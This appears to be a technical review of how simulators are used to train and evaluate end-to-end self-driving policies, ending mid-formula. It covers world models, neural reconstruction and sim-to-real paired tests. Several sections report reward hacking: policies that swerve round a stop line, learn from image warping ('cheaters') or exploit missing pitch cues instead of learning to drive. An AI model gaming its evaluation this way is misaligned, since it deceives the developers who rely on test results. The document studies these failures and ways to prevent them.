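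The high cameras captured vehicles that a test car's cameras would have missed. To measure the effect, the researchers removed the road users hidden from the car's view and ran the tests again. VAD's driving score rose from 62.3 to 65.9 and UniAD's rose by less than a point, while TCP's fell by nearly two. Scenes recorded from a car may therefore be slightly too easy, but the effect was small and did not hold for every policy.

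DriveE2E's traffic is realistic, but its images still differ from real ones. The researchers trained an object detector on DriveE2E's images and measured how well it found vehicles. It scored 0.632 on other DriveE2E images but only 0.129 on real images from nuScenes, where a detector trained on real images scored 0.591. They attribute most of the drop to differences between the cameras, such as resolution and image processing, and point out that detectors also do worse when trained on one set of real cameras and tested on another. They didn't measure such a case for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from CARLA's graphics. They also haven't tested any of the five policies on a road.

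### When simulators disagree

Two simulators can score the same driving differently because their designers define good driving differently. CARLA penalizes running a red light almost as heavily as hitting another vehicle. nuPlan's score ignores red lights, penalizes hard braking and strongly rewards progress. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note that running a red light can therefore raise the score.

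Smaller differences, such as how a simulator defines a red-light violation, also matter. When Sisask and colleagues moved their Tartu policies to CARLA, one policy committed a large number of these violations. The researchers watched 110 of them, and in about 84% the car had already crossed the stop line when the light turned red. Their own simulator, where the policy was trained, would not have penalised these cases, because it penalises a car only if it touches the line while the light is red. CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but not yet fully entered the junction.

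The other 16% came from a real fault. In the training simulator the stop line covers only the lane entering the junction, and the policy had learned to swerve into the oncoming lane and drive round it. This is reward hacking, in which a policy earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. A test in the training simulator would have missed the fault because the simulator could not register the manoeuvre as a violation. CARLA exposed it because its check covers the junction instead of a line across one lane. This is a good reason to test a policy in a simulator it has not trained in, but somebody still has to watch the recordings to separate real faults from differences in how the simulators define a violation.

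The stop-sign violations also needed to be checked by eye, and the researchers watched 117 of them. In 62%, the car had nobody to give way to. In another 24%, it stopped for other traffic, but before or after the sign. Only the remaining 14% were dangerous. The Tartu map doesn't distinguish stop signs from give-way signs, and the researchers had chosen to treat them all as give-way signs.

Such differences can reverse a ranking. Sisask and colleagues trained two networks, and on one set of CARLA routes the first completed 80% of the distance and the second 52%. The first also hit fewer vehicles and left the road far less often. But its driving score was 17 and the second's was 27, largely because the first ran red lights at three times the rate.

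Results can also vary by chance. A simulator uses a sequence of random numbers to decide things such as how traffic behaves, and the seed is the number that starts the sequence. Sisask and colleagues ran every CARLA route three times because the outcome depends on the seed. The weaker network's 52% completion rate on the routes just mentioned had a spread of 9 percentage points either way.

A fixed seed can make a run easier to repeat, which helps engineers trace faults, but it also hides the variation between runs. If a policy fails a scenario in one run out of ten, a single run will miss the problem 90% of the time, and three runs will miss it 73% of the time. Developers need 22 runs for a 90% chance of seeing at least one failure. For the same reason, when a new version fails a scenario that the old one passed, one run of each can't show whether the policy got worse.

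### Policies trained only in synthetic traffic

GIGAFLOW did very well in scenes taken from real drives after training only on simple roads with invented traffic, which suggests that such simulations are relevant to real driving. Researchers at Apple trained the policy by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which copies of one policy control all the road users and learn from each other's behaviour. It drove 1.6 billion km in simulation, without any human examples, on randomly stretched and mirrored versions of eight synthetic maps that together contain only 136 km of road. Training took less than ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors.

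The variety comes from the other drivers. The reward combines reaching a destination, avoiding collisions, staying in lane and obeying signals, and each simulated driver weights these goals differently. Some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against traffic. No driver can observe another's weights or destination, so the policy has to handle unexpected behavior.

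Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the policy, without further training, in CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, a simulator that uses Waymo's recorded drives. It beat the best specialist policy in each. It had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenarios. The researchers judged nine of these unavoidable, for example because another road user appeared inside the car. In four others a pedestrian walked into the car, and in the remaining two another vehicle ran a red light. The researchers blamed the policy for five of the 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenarios.

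The researchers judged their own policy, although they published videos of every infraction. Sisask and colleagues report results that support the view that the benchmark itself causes many of the collisions. The recorded human drives register a collision in 0.61% of Waymax scenarios, compared with 0.43% for GIGAFLOW. At that level, the collision rate is no longer a good measure of which policy drives better.

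Other groups have had mixed success repeating the work. The Tartu policies scored about 30 on CARLA's standard routes, where GIGAFLOW scored 93, and the better of the two collided in 2.2% of Waymax scenarios. Their networks were a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's and trained on a single city. In *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues report that their open-source version matches GIGAFLOW's benchmark results after training entirely on synthetic data in CARLA maps, using one graphics processor instead of eight. Their code and policies are published, so other researchers can check the result directly.

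These results support using synthetic roads and traffic to train driving decisions, but they leave open how to train a policy that drives from images. GIGAFLOW and its successors receive the positions and speeds of nearby road users as numbers instead of camera images, so they are not end-to-end policies. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a teacher policy first learns by self-play from object positions. A second policy then learns to imitate it from simulated camera images while driving in the same traffic. According to the paper, the learned behaviour carries over to real camera images after light adaptation of the perception part.

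Policies can also reach such scores without training in wholly synthetic traffic. *DriveZero* (Wang, 2026) turned real recordings into interactive worlds and trained a teacher policy in them by reinforcement learning. With a search over possible actions at test time, the teacher averaged 93.57 on nuPlan, higher than the recorded human drives. A camera-only policy then learned from the teacher.

The benchmarks are weak evidence of how such policies would drive among humans. nuPlan and Waymax take their roads and starting positions from real drives, but in these tests variants of IDM controlled the other cars. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that self-play policies can diverge from human behaviour and may be unable to coordinate safely with people. Sisask and colleagues found a clear case of such divergence in 63 scenarios where a car on a main road met another emerging from a side road with a stop line.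 In 59% of them, the car on the main road gave way. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one scenario. The cars never collided, because the same policy was driving both.

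## Simulators built from real footage, and policies that exploit their flaws

Simulators built from real footage keep the variety of real streets that MetaDrive and CARLA lack, but a camera records each moment from only one position. When the policy steers differently from the human driver, the simulator needs an image that the camera never took. Developers can shift the recorded pixels, rebuild the scene in three dimensions, or have a neural network generate the image. Every method leaves errors in the image, and a policy in training can learn to use those errors instead of learning to drive.

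### Shifting a recorded image

A reprojective simulator keeps its distance estimates in a depth map, with one value for every pixel. From these it works out where each point lies relative to the new camera position and projects it back onto a flat image. If the camera moves sideways by s metres, a point at distance Z moves across the image by

Δu = f · s / Z

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With f = 900 and a shift of 1 m, a lane marking 10 m ahead moves 90 pixels and a tree 50 m ahead moves 18. The simulator fills the gaps this leaves from earlier frames if it can and paints in the rest.

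comma.ai's simulator of 2021 was cruder. It had no depth map and treated everything in the image as part of a flat road. Suppose the camera is 1.2 m above the ground. A point 60 cm up on the back of a car 10 m ahead lies on the same line of sight as a patch of road 20 m ahead, so the simulator would move it 45 pixels instead of 90. The bottom of the car would move the full 90, and the car would appear to lean.

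A depth map corrects this, but Goff and colleagues list several remaining faults. Errors in the depth map move objects by the wrong amount. If the map puts the tree at 40 m instead of 50, the tree moves 22.5 pixels instead of 18. Reprojection also moves surfaces without recalculating the light that falls on them, which is a serious problem at night. When a car moves to the left, the light from its headlamps should move too, but in the shifted image it stays on the same patch of road.

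Other road users repeat their recorded movements, as in DriveE2E, so they can't react to the simulated car. Goff and colleagues call this the counterfactual problem.

Image errors grow with distance from the recorded position, so the simulator's range is only about 4 m. That is enough for practising lane-keeping but allows only small changes of speed. A simulated car that drives 1 m/s slower than the human did is 4 m behind after four seconds.

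### Rebuilding the scene in three dimensions

Neural reconstruction combines all the images from a drive into one model of the scene. In a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network takes a position in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour and a density. To render a pixel, the simulator follows the line of sight from the camera and adds up the colours along it:

C = Σ Tᵢ αᵢ cᵢ

Here cᵢ is the colour at point i, αᵢ is the share of light that the point blocks, and Tᵢ is the share that gets past everything in front of the point. If the line passes through a haze that blocks 10% of the light and then meets a car that blocks 90% of the rest, the haze has a weight of 0.1 in the pixel's colour and the car has a weight of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Training adjusts the network until the rendered pixels match the recorded ones. A newer method, 3D Gaussian splatting, replaces the network with many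 soft coloured blobs, which a graphics processor can draw much faster.

In *NeuroNCAP*, Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2025) used a NeRF to stage near-collisions too dangerous to film. They took 14 drives from nuScenes, removed the moving vehicles, and put one back on a collision course with the test car. This vehicle either stood in the test car's lane, drifted into it from the oncoming side, or crossed from a side road. If the test car held its speed and steering, it would crash after about four seconds.

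Each closed-loop run continues until the car crashes or the danger has passed. A run scores 5 if the car avoids a crash and 4 × (1 − v/v₀) if it doesn't, where v is the impact speed and v₀ is the impact speed if the car had done nothing. A car that cuts a 10 m/s impact to 4 m/s scores 2.4.

The researchers ran each scenario 100 times with small random changes. These are the shares of runs that ended in a crash:

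| Planner | Stationary vehicle | Oncoming vehicle | Crossing vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, network only | 88% | 98% | 80% |
| UniAD with a collision-avoidance step | 35% | 92% | 79% |
| VAD, network only | 96% | 99.6% | 82% |
| VAD with a collision-avoidance step | 29% | 74% | 50% |
| Simple braking rule | 10% | 100% | 100% |

The braking rule uses UniAD's own detections and brakes for anything within two seconds' travel ahead. It avoided 90% of the crashes with stationary vehicles, so UniAD must have detected most of the vehicles it drove into. Poor images are therefore unlikely to explain those crashes.

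Ljungbergh and colleagues also ran both policies on rendered copies of the original drives. UniAD's displacement error over three seconds rose only from 1.16 m to 1.24 m, and its detection score barely changed. VAD's error rose from 1.01 m to 1.16 m, and its detection score fell from 0.449 to 0.413. The networks evidently recognise rendered cars, but this doesn't establish that they would brake or swerve at the same moment on a real road.

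The NeRF can't render pedestrians, whose bodies change shape, and it can't reproduce rain accurately. Artefacts appear on very close objects and when the car strays far from the recorded path. The other vehicle follows a fixed course, whatever the policy does. *Gen-NCAP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses some of these limits with objects generated from text prompts, including pedestrians. A second network then repairs blurred areas and badly fitted objects in each frame. The repairs make the images more realistic, but they fill the damaged areas with plausible detail that no camera recorded.

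### openpilot in AlpaSim

AlpaSim, NVIDIA's open-source simulator, runs rendering, traffic, vehicle physics and the policy as separate programs, so developers can replace one and keep the rest. Its standard renderer, NuRec, uses Gaussian splatting. In the tests described in *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), a collision or a departure from the road counts only while the car is within 4 m of its recorded path. This limits scoring to places where the images are reliable, but it ignores crashes further away.

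NuRec takes about 75 minutes to rebuild a scene. *Instant NuRec* (2026) describes a network that does it in about 1.5 seconds with slightly worse images. When the researchers ran five policy configurations in 140 scenes, six times each, the configurations ranked in the same order with both methods.

In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran openpilot's production model in AlpaSim on 433 test scenes. A run scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road, or strays 4 m or more from its route. Otherwise the score depends on progress, with full marks for covering 80% of the human driver's distance. openpilot averaged 0.377 and scored zero in 247 scenes.

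The test is hard on a driver-assistance system, because openpilot has no route input and can't turn at junctions. Its planned speed also tended to fall until the car stopped. In HUGSIM, another simulator that uses reconstructed scenes, openpilot completed only 22% of its routes on average but had the best no-collision score of the seven systems. Gao and colleagues attribute that score to the stalling, since a car that hardly moves has few chances to hit anything.

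They then added a route input and retrained openpilot's small policy network, leaving the vision network unchanged. Training on recorded drives, together with a rule-based layer that set the speed, raised the AlpaSim score to 0.766. Also training on situations the policy had reached in AlpaSim raised it to 0.907. This second gain came from better steering, while the number of collisions with vehicles in front stayed at about 15.

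The recorded traffic made it hard to improve the policy's speed control. When Gao and colleagues made the car stop and wait exactly as the human had, the score did not measurably improve. The scoring did not account for traffic lights, and the recorded vehicle behind would hit a car that stopped correctly but set off a little late, so tuning a policy to this score does little to make it stop at red lights.

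AlpaSim also has ordinary software faults. NVIDIA's *AlpaSim. E2E Closed Loop Challenge* keeps the leaderboard results from before and after a correction, and lists a fault that can select the wrong lane in 10 of 1,485 public scenarios before the policy starts driving.

### Generating the next image

A world model produces images without first building a three-dimensional scene. comma.ai's version compresses the images from both cameras into 16,384 numbers, a twelfth of the original count. To make the next frame, it starts with random noise in this compressed form. The main network receives the noise, two seconds of earlier frames, the car's commanded movement, and one second of footage from later in the recording. It estimates the direction from the noise to a plausible frame, and the program moves a fifteenth of the way. After 15 rounds of estimating and moving, a decoder turns the result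 into images. The program then adds the new frame to the earlier ones and repeats the process, making five frames per simulated second.

To train the network, developers mix a compressed real frame o with noise ε:

o_τ = τε + (1 − τ)o

With τ = 0.25, the mixture is a quarter noise. The network learns to estimate o − ε, the direction from the noise to the real frame. Errors can build up because each generated frame becomes an input for the next. Goff and colleagues therefore also added noise to the earlier frames in 30% of training examples, so that the network learned to continue from imperfect images.

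Footage from later in the recording gives the simulated drive a known ending, but it also affects what the network generates. In one example that Goff and colleagues published, a traffic light turns green to fit the later frames. The colour of a generated light therefore depends on what the human driver did next.

Generated road users can in principle react to the car, but only in ways the network has learned from its training footage. Lou Tiancheng, chief technology officer of the driverless-taxi company Pony.ai, argued in KrASIA that recordings of human driving show how people respond to other people, and that once an AI driver behaves differently, developers have to observe how people respond to it.

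Other companies use world models to create situations that their cars have rarely or never met. Waymo (2026) built its model on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind, and adapted it to produce lidar data (distance measurements from a laser scanner) as well as camera images. Engineers can change the car's path, rearrange the road and its traffic, or set the weather with a text description. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded street and an elephant. The company reports that its images stay realistic on routes where reconstructions do not, but it gives no measurements, and it has no recordings to compare the invented scenes with.

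The British company Wayve launched GAIA-3 in December 2025 to evaluate its driving system (James, 2025, *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation*). According to EVMagz, the model has 15 billion parameters, about twice as many as its predecessor, GAIA-2, and was trained on about ten times as much data. GAIA-2 generates video from the car's motion, the arrangement of other road users, the road layout and environmental conditions (*GAIA-2*, 2025).

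NVIDIA's OmniDreams can replace NuRec inside AlpaSim. It generates a realistic scene from a simple drawing of lane lines and vehicle boxes. The simulator controls where each vehicle is, while OmniDreams determines what it looks like. The four-camera version generates 16 frames at a time, so the policy has to follow a path it has already chosen for about half a second before it can react to anything new.

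### Measuring generated video

Goff and colleagues measured the quality of generated frames with LPIPS, which runs a generated image and the real one through an image-recognition network and compares their internal features. Identical images score 0. A real image that has been compressed and restored scores 0.148, so the world model can't be expected to do better. Larger networks and more training data both improved the score. comma.ai also tested whether compression alone would harm a policy, by training one on reprojected images that had gone through the compressor. *openpilot 0.10* reports a negligible loss.

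LPIPS needs a matching real frame, and none exists once the car leaves the recorded path. The Fréchet video distance (FVD) compares a collection of generated videos with a collection of real ones instead. For a single feature with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is

d = (μ_real − μ_gen)² + (σ_real − σ_gen)²

If a feature averages 3 in real videos and 5 in generated ones, with the same spread in both, the distance is 4. The full measure compares many features at once.

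NVIDIA used FVD to compare its two renderers, NuRec and OmniDreams. They scored about the same near the recorded path. As the car moved away from it, NuRec's score worsened sharply, while OmniDreams' score worsened much less. But OmniDreams' images got worse over time, with FVD rising from 95.5 in the first five seconds of a 20-second drive to 268.4 in the last five.

A good FVD shows only that the videos look realistic as a group. A video that shows the car half a metre too far to the left could still score well, so NVIDIA also ran a lane detector on the generated images. When NVIDIA switched to a faster decoder, FVD almost doubled, from 24.8 to 45.4, but the lane-detection score fell only from 0.828 to 0.813.

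To check motion, Goff and colleagues used Pose Net, a network that estimates the car's movement and lane position from video. They commanded a smooth shift of 0.5 m to one side over 25 frames (five seconds), then let the world model recover. Across 1,500 simulated drives, Pose Net measured an average shift that was in the right direction but less than 0.5 m. Pose Net's own errors average about 16 cm for lane lines in real video. Random errors would largely cancel out over so many drives, but Pose Net may also consistently underestimate shifts, which would account for some of the shortfall.

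Such a shortfall could affect how strongly a policy steers. Suppose the video shows a shift of 0.4 m when the simulated car has moved 0.5 m. The policy would learn to respond to an apparent 0.4 m shift with the correction for 0.5 m, so on a real road it would steer back 25% too hard.

Version 0.11 predicts each frame with and without the commanded motion and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. *openpilot 0.11* reports that this made the video follow commands much more closely. It also shows 1 m shifts side by side with those from the reprojective simulator, which follows commands exactly.

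NVIDIA also ran four policies in 501 scenes to test whether the choice of renderer affects their ranking. The ranking was the same with NuRec and OmniDreams. NVIDIA describes this as direct evidence that OmniDreams is a faithful proxy for the real world, but both sets of results came from simulators, and three of the four policies were the same network, Alpamayo 1.5, using four, two or one of its cameras. Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* concludes that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for evaluating a world model for safety-critical use.

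### The policy that read the warp

comma.ai discovered that a policy can exploit its training simulator's flaws when it first trained policies to recover from mistakes, in its flat-road simulator of 2021.

The simulator pushed the car off course, warped the recorded image to match, and gave the human's path as the correct answer. The image needed no warping when the car was on that path, and was distorted in one direction to the left of it and in the other to the right. The network learned to find the correct path from the distortion alone, because this was easier than learning where people drive.

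The policy drove well in the simulator. On a real road, where no image is warped, it always predicted that the car was already on the correct path, so it never corrected its drift. The simulator was meant to fix that fault. comma.ai called such policies "cheaters".

Reconstructed scenes carry a similar risk. NuRec's images deteriorate as the car leaves the recorded path, so a policy trained on them could learn to treat blur as a sign that the car is off course.

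### Limiting what the vision network passes on

comma.ai judged that removing every obvious artefact from the images would be extremely hard, so it tried to hide the artefacts from the policy. It first trained a vision network on real, unwarped recordings to condense each image into a list of numbers. It then froze this network and trained a smaller one in the simulator, using only those numbers as input. Information about warping doesn't help to predict a path from unwarped images, so the vision network had no need to pass it on.

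Some of it still got through, so comma.ai penalized the amount of information in the list, which pushed the vision network to discard unnecessary information. The resulting policy worked both in the simulator and on the road.

The later version that Goff and colleagues describe adds random noise to the list during training. This limits how much information each number can carry:

capacity = ½ log₂(1 + SNR) bits

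SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, the variance of the number divided by the variance of the noise. With an SNR of 3, each number has a capacity of ½ log₂ 4 = 1 bit, so 700 numbers can carry 700 bits, which is roughly comma.ai's total limit. With an SNR of 15, each number can carry 2 bits, so 350 numbers are enough. An uncompressed colour image of 128 × 256 pixels takes up about 786,000 bits.

The 700-bit limit alone doesn't rule out cheating. A signal that the car is to the left or right of its path, by one of eight distances, needs only 4 bits. The method works because those bits would take up space that the vision network needs for predicting paths from real images, so it depends on how that network trains as well as on the limit. *openpilot 0.11* acknowledges that the risk of cheating also restricted the improvements comma.ai could make to its policies.

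In *Argus*, Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026) keep photographic artefacts out of the training that teaches the policy to drive. The policy first learns from plain coloured drawings of what the car's cameras would see. A second network then learns to produce the same internal features from realistic images, while the driving part stays unchanged. In AlpaSim, the policy beat a planner trained on 1,800 hours of driving, using 2.2 hours of reconstructed images for this second step. The drawings are incomplete, however. The reconstructed scenes came without traffic-light colours, so the researchers drew every light unlit when they matched the drawings to the images.

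### Acceleration without the nose movement

Simulated motion can also contain flaws that a policy exploits. A real car's nose dips when it brakes and rises when it accelerates. This rotation, called pitch, moves the horizon in the camera image. comma.ai's simulator takes changes in the car's position and orientation as input, and for a time these inputs included changes of speed without the matching pitch.

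Policies trained this way held whatever speed they started at instead of settling on a sensible motorway speed, so a car might stay at 55 mph indefinitely on an empty road. Engineers had noticed that policies learned to brake and accelerate only when the simulation included a lot of random pitch. They traced this to the simulation's failure to link pitch to acceleration, and concluded that the policies had been exploiting that flaw. One possible explanation is that the recorded footage still showed the pitch caused by the human driver's braking and acceleration, while the simulated car's own changes of speed produced none, so a policy could have inferred the human's actions from the pitch.

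With realistic pitch, two of six test runs converged on a suitable speed, compared with none of nine before the fix. comma.ai considers this a big improvement, but the sample is small. If the fix had no effect, two successes in 15 runs would both fall among these six by chance one time in seven. Four of the six runs still failed, so pitch was probably not the only cause. The reprojective simulator's narrow range of speeds is another likely one.

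### Can a small policy cheat a large simulator?

*openpilot 0.11* proposes a more general protection against cheating. The release notes state that as long as the policy is smaller than its learned simulator, "it won't cheat". They link this to the "Big World Hypothesis", the idea that the world is always far more complex than any agent in it. A small network could easily learn the simple rule behind the flat-road warp, but a policy much smaller than comma.ai's two-billion-parameter world model can't reproduce everything that model does. The production model that Gao and colleagues tested has about 382 million parameters, only 16 million of them in the policy network.

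Some evidence fits the claim. Policies trained in the world model hold their lane in MetaDrive, and drivers use them on real roads. A policy that relied on generated artefacts as heavily as the 2021 policy relied on warping would drift in both places. The world model also removes the cue that the 2021 policy exploited. It generates every frame, even when the car is on the recorded path, so no untouched image marks the correct position.

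That advantage doesn't depend on size, though. A policy can exploit the simulator without reproducing all of it, because it needs only one image feature that correlates with the correct answer. If a world model slightly blurred the lane lines whenever the car was too far left, a small network could learn to steer right when it detected the blur.

comma.ai's world model has several possible weaknesses of this kind. Its video may understate sideways shifts. Its images also depend on later footage from the same recording, which helps to determine the correct action too. Any trace of that footage in a generated frame could help the policy predict the answer without judging the scene. In addition, separate code still calculates how the car moves, and a larger image network would not correct a fault like the missing pitch.

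The existing results can't isolate the effect of policy size, because comma.ai also used other safeguards. Goff and colleagues froze the vision network during on-policy training and limited its output to about 700 bits. In version 0.11, the vision network still trains separately on recordings. A direct test would train small and large policies in the same world model, with and without the information limit, and compare them in an unrelated simulator. *openpilot 0.11* reports no such experiment.

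Other developers already use policies that are at least as large as their simulators. Alpamayo 1.5 has about 10 billion parameters, five times as many as OmniDreams, in which NVIDIA tests it. NVIDIA also turned OmniDreams into a driving policy of about two billion parameters. This policy collided in 4.2% of scenes, compared with 6.9% for Alpamayo 1.5. NuRec supplied the images for that test, so the policy's lead can't have come from exploiting flaws in OmniDreams' video. But NVIDIA trained the policy on recorded drives, so the result doesn't show whether a policy of that size would learn to exploit such flaws if it were trained inside OmniDreams.

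Gao and colleagues' results are more relevant to whether a policy depends on one simulator's flaws. After they trained openpilot in AlpaSim, its score in HUGSIM, where it had not been trained, rose from 0.182 to 0.460. A policy that had mainly learned the quirks of AlpaSim's images would probably not have improved so much. But HUGSIM also uses reconstructed scenes, so the policy could still rely on flaws that the two simulators share.

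## Checking whether simulator results predict the road

Two simulators can agree and still be wrong about how a policy will drive on the road. To check a simulator, developers have to run the same software through the same situation in simulation and in reality. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of disagreement. If a policy passes in simulation but fails on the road, the simulation result gave developers false confidence. If it fails only in simulation, the result is a false alarm, and engineers may spend weeks correcting driving that was fine.

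### How a paired test works

A paired test usually begins with a real drive on a closed track or a public road. Engineers record the sensor data, the car's position and speed, the movements of other road users, and the software version. They then rebuild the scene in the simulator, give the simulated car the real one's position and speed, and let the same software drive. Waabi, which develops driverless trucks, starts from a freeze-frame that also includes the state of the driving model, according to *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results* in Transport Topics. Without that state, a policy such as openpilot's, which uses the last two seconds of video, would begin the simulated test with no information from those two seconds.

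Engineers can also work in the other direction, by finding a dangerous situation in the simulator and staging it on a track with dummies. Either way, they can compare the simulated and real trajectories, events (such as hard braking or crossing a lane line) and verdicts. If they test several policies, they can compare the rankings too.

Comparing one track run with one simulator run is not enough, because a real car never repeats a drive exactly. If two track runs of the same test differ by 2 m, a 2 m difference between the track and the simulator is not evidence of a fault in the simulator.

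### Images, behaviour and safety conclusions

A simulator can match the road in some respects and not in others. MetaDrive's images don't look much like a real road, yet the two policies that kept their lanes there went on to steer users' cars. Conversely, a policy could pass in a simulator with perfect images but no steering delay and still weave on the road, where each correction takes effect late.

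Similar behaviour can lead to different safety conclusions. Suppose a car stops 20 cm short of a pedestrian in simulation but 20 cm too far on the track. The stopping points differ by only 40 cm, but the track run ends in a collision. If the car instead passes the pedestrian 6 m away in simulation and 14 m away on the track, the behaviour differs much more, but both runs are safe.

Overall statistics can also match for the wrong reasons. *Simulator realism* (Urtasun, 2025), an article by Waabi's chief executive, describes how a truck might brake hard equally often in simulation and on the road, but for different reasons. It might falsely detect pedestrians in crowded simulated scenes and misinterpret scraps of tyre on the real road. Engineers who used the simulator to find the cause of the braking on the road would then work on the wrong fault.

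Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies, of which 107 compared sensor data or perception results, 96 compared driving behaviour, and only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions. Full-size vehicles appeared in 76 studies, and only eight tested a complete end-to-end system.

### A small car and its virtual twin

*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) was an early comparison of simulated and real driving, using a 1:16-scale car and a virtual copy of the car and its track. A neural network steered the car from camera images round the 11 m track at up to 5 km/h. Each of the three network designs tested first drove 50 laps in both the real and virtual settings without leaving the track. The distributions of steering angles in the two settings were statistically indistinguishable, so a comparison of steering alone would have made the simulator look accurate. But the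 car's position on the track differed for all three designs, and the real car followed a more jagged path.

The researchers then disturbed the camera images during the drive with 19 effects, such as blur, fog and changes in brightness, at five strengths each. Testing three networks this way gave 285 pairs of runs, each with one run in simulation and one on the real car. They scored each failure from 0 to 15, with the highest scores for leaving the track early and not returning. The scores were equal in 58% of the pairs, worse on the real car in 27% and worse in simulation in 15%. The best network averaged 6.0 in simulation and 8.2 on the real car, and the worst averaged 9.2 and 9.4. The simulator understated the failures but ranked the three networks correctly.

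The simulator understated problems in the other kind of test, but it overstated the effect of adversarial patterns, which are image changes computed to make a network steer the wrong way. Of 36 pairs, 16 were worse in simulation and none was worse on the real car.

In 86 tests the simulated car completed its lap without leaving the track, but the real car left the track in 25 of them. Stocco and colleagues predicted most of these failures from the network's uncertainty in simulation. They ran the network several times on each simulated image, switching off random parts of the network each time, and used the variation in steering to measure uncertainty. Repeating only the 42 most uncertain tests on the real car would have caught 21 of the 25 failures.

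The researchers trained a separate network for each world. This is an important weakness in a paired test, because some of the difference may come from the training and not from the simulator.

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) also uses a small car, but adds intermediate steps to separate the causes of a mismatch. It tests a modular and an end-to-end system in four settings: pure simulation, a physical car in simulated surroundings, a mixture of real and virtual surroundings, and fully real driving. If a failure first appears when the physical car replaces the simulated one, for example, the vehicle model is a likely cause.

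### A full-size car and a hesitating pedestrian

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes a paired test with a full-size car at a Californian test site. The car ran Apollo, Baidu's open-source modular driving system. It had to turn right at a junction while a pedestrian began to cross, hesitated and walked on. The researchers counted a run as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other.

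They simulated 1,294 variations, of which about 2% were unsafe. From these they chose two unsafe cases, three safe cases close to the unsafe ones and two clearly safe cases, then staged each two to five times with a dummy on a motorised platform:

| Verdict in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe on track | Safe on track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Safe | 15 | 1 | 14 |

The simulator and track verdicts agreed in 19 of the 23 runs, but the distances often differed. In one case, the closest distance was 4.8 m in simulation and ranged from 3.4 m to 14.4 m on the track. In another, it was a safe 5.9 m in simulation but 1.9 m in one of three track runs, the only case of false confidence in the table.

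To examine the gap, Fremont and colleagues ran each test five more times in the simulator, using the timings measured on the track. The simulated paths were much closer to one another than to the real path, so random variation in the simulator explains only part of the difference. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight slope accurately.

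One run in 15 was safe in simulation but unsafe on the track. Almost all of the 1,294 variations were safe in simulation, so if one in 15 of those were unsafe on the track, the simulator would have missed about 85 dangerous cases, compared with about 16 found. The true number missed is probably much lower, because ten of the 15 runs, including the one that failed, came from cases chosen for being close to unsafe ones.

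The sample is also very small. Five unsafe runs out of eight are compatible with a true unsafe rate from about 25% to 90%. Larger samples take a lot of work, since eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half-day for about 25 runs.

### Waabi's realism score

Waabi applies paired testing to its full-size trucks. It rebuilds real drives in its simulator, Waabi World, lets the same software release drive there for typically tens of seconds while other road users react, and calculates

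realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

The distance is between the truck's real and simulated paths. Urtasun reports a score of 99.7% and shows five examples with scores from 99.0% to 99.8%.

The article does not state what the distance is relative to. If it is the length of the drive, a 0.3% error over 500 m is 1.5 m, enough to put a truck across a lane line. If it is a shorter length, the match is much closer. The five examples show ordinary lane changes or merging traffic, and Urtasun does not report the number of tests or separate results for collisions and near misses. She calls the score "irrefutable evidence" that the simulator reproduces real driving, but the published results support only the narrower conclusion that Waabi World can closely reproduce routine motorway manoeuvres.

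### Ranking policies correctly

Developers who only want to choose the better of two policies can tolerate a simulator whose scores are too high or too low, provided it ranks the policies correctly. Robotics researchers have developed measures for this. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) judges a simulator mainly by whether it preserves the ranking of policies and the kinds of change that make them fail. *SimFoundry* (2026) also measures how serious the ranking errors are, using the mean maximum rank violation:

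MMRV = (1/M) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|

M is the number of policies and Rᵢ is the real success rate of policy i. The maximum covers only policies j that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to i, and is zero if there are none. Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 78% and 50% of real tests. If the simulator swaps the first two, the MMRV is (2 + 2 + 0) / 3 = 1.3 percentage points. If it swaps the last two, the MMRV is (0 + 28 + 28) / 3 = 18.7 percentage points. The second swap gets a larger penalty because it could lead a developer to choose a much worse policy.

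The same approach can test an open-loop score. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) compares errors on recorded drives with closed-loop driving in CARLA and on a small physical car. Giving more weight to moments when the policy was uncertain raised the correlation with CARLA results by 13%, and the weighted score also did better in tests on the physical car.

To check a simulator's ranking, developers have to drive policies that did badly in simulation, as well as those that did well, on the road or a track. They have little reason to test the ones that failed, since these may be dangerous and are unlikely to be released, so false alarms can go unnoticed for a long time. For example, road experience with comma.ai's on-policy versions can't show whether MetaDrive was right to fail the version trained only on recordings.

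### Using simulator runs to sharpen a road estimate

Even an imperfect simulator can make a road estimate more precise if its errors are consistent. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, a paper from NVIDIA, use a statistical technique called control variates. Developers drive n scenes on the road and repeat them in the simulator, then run N further scenes in the simulator alone. The estimate of the road average is

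estimate = F̄ + β(Ḡ_N − Ḡ_n)

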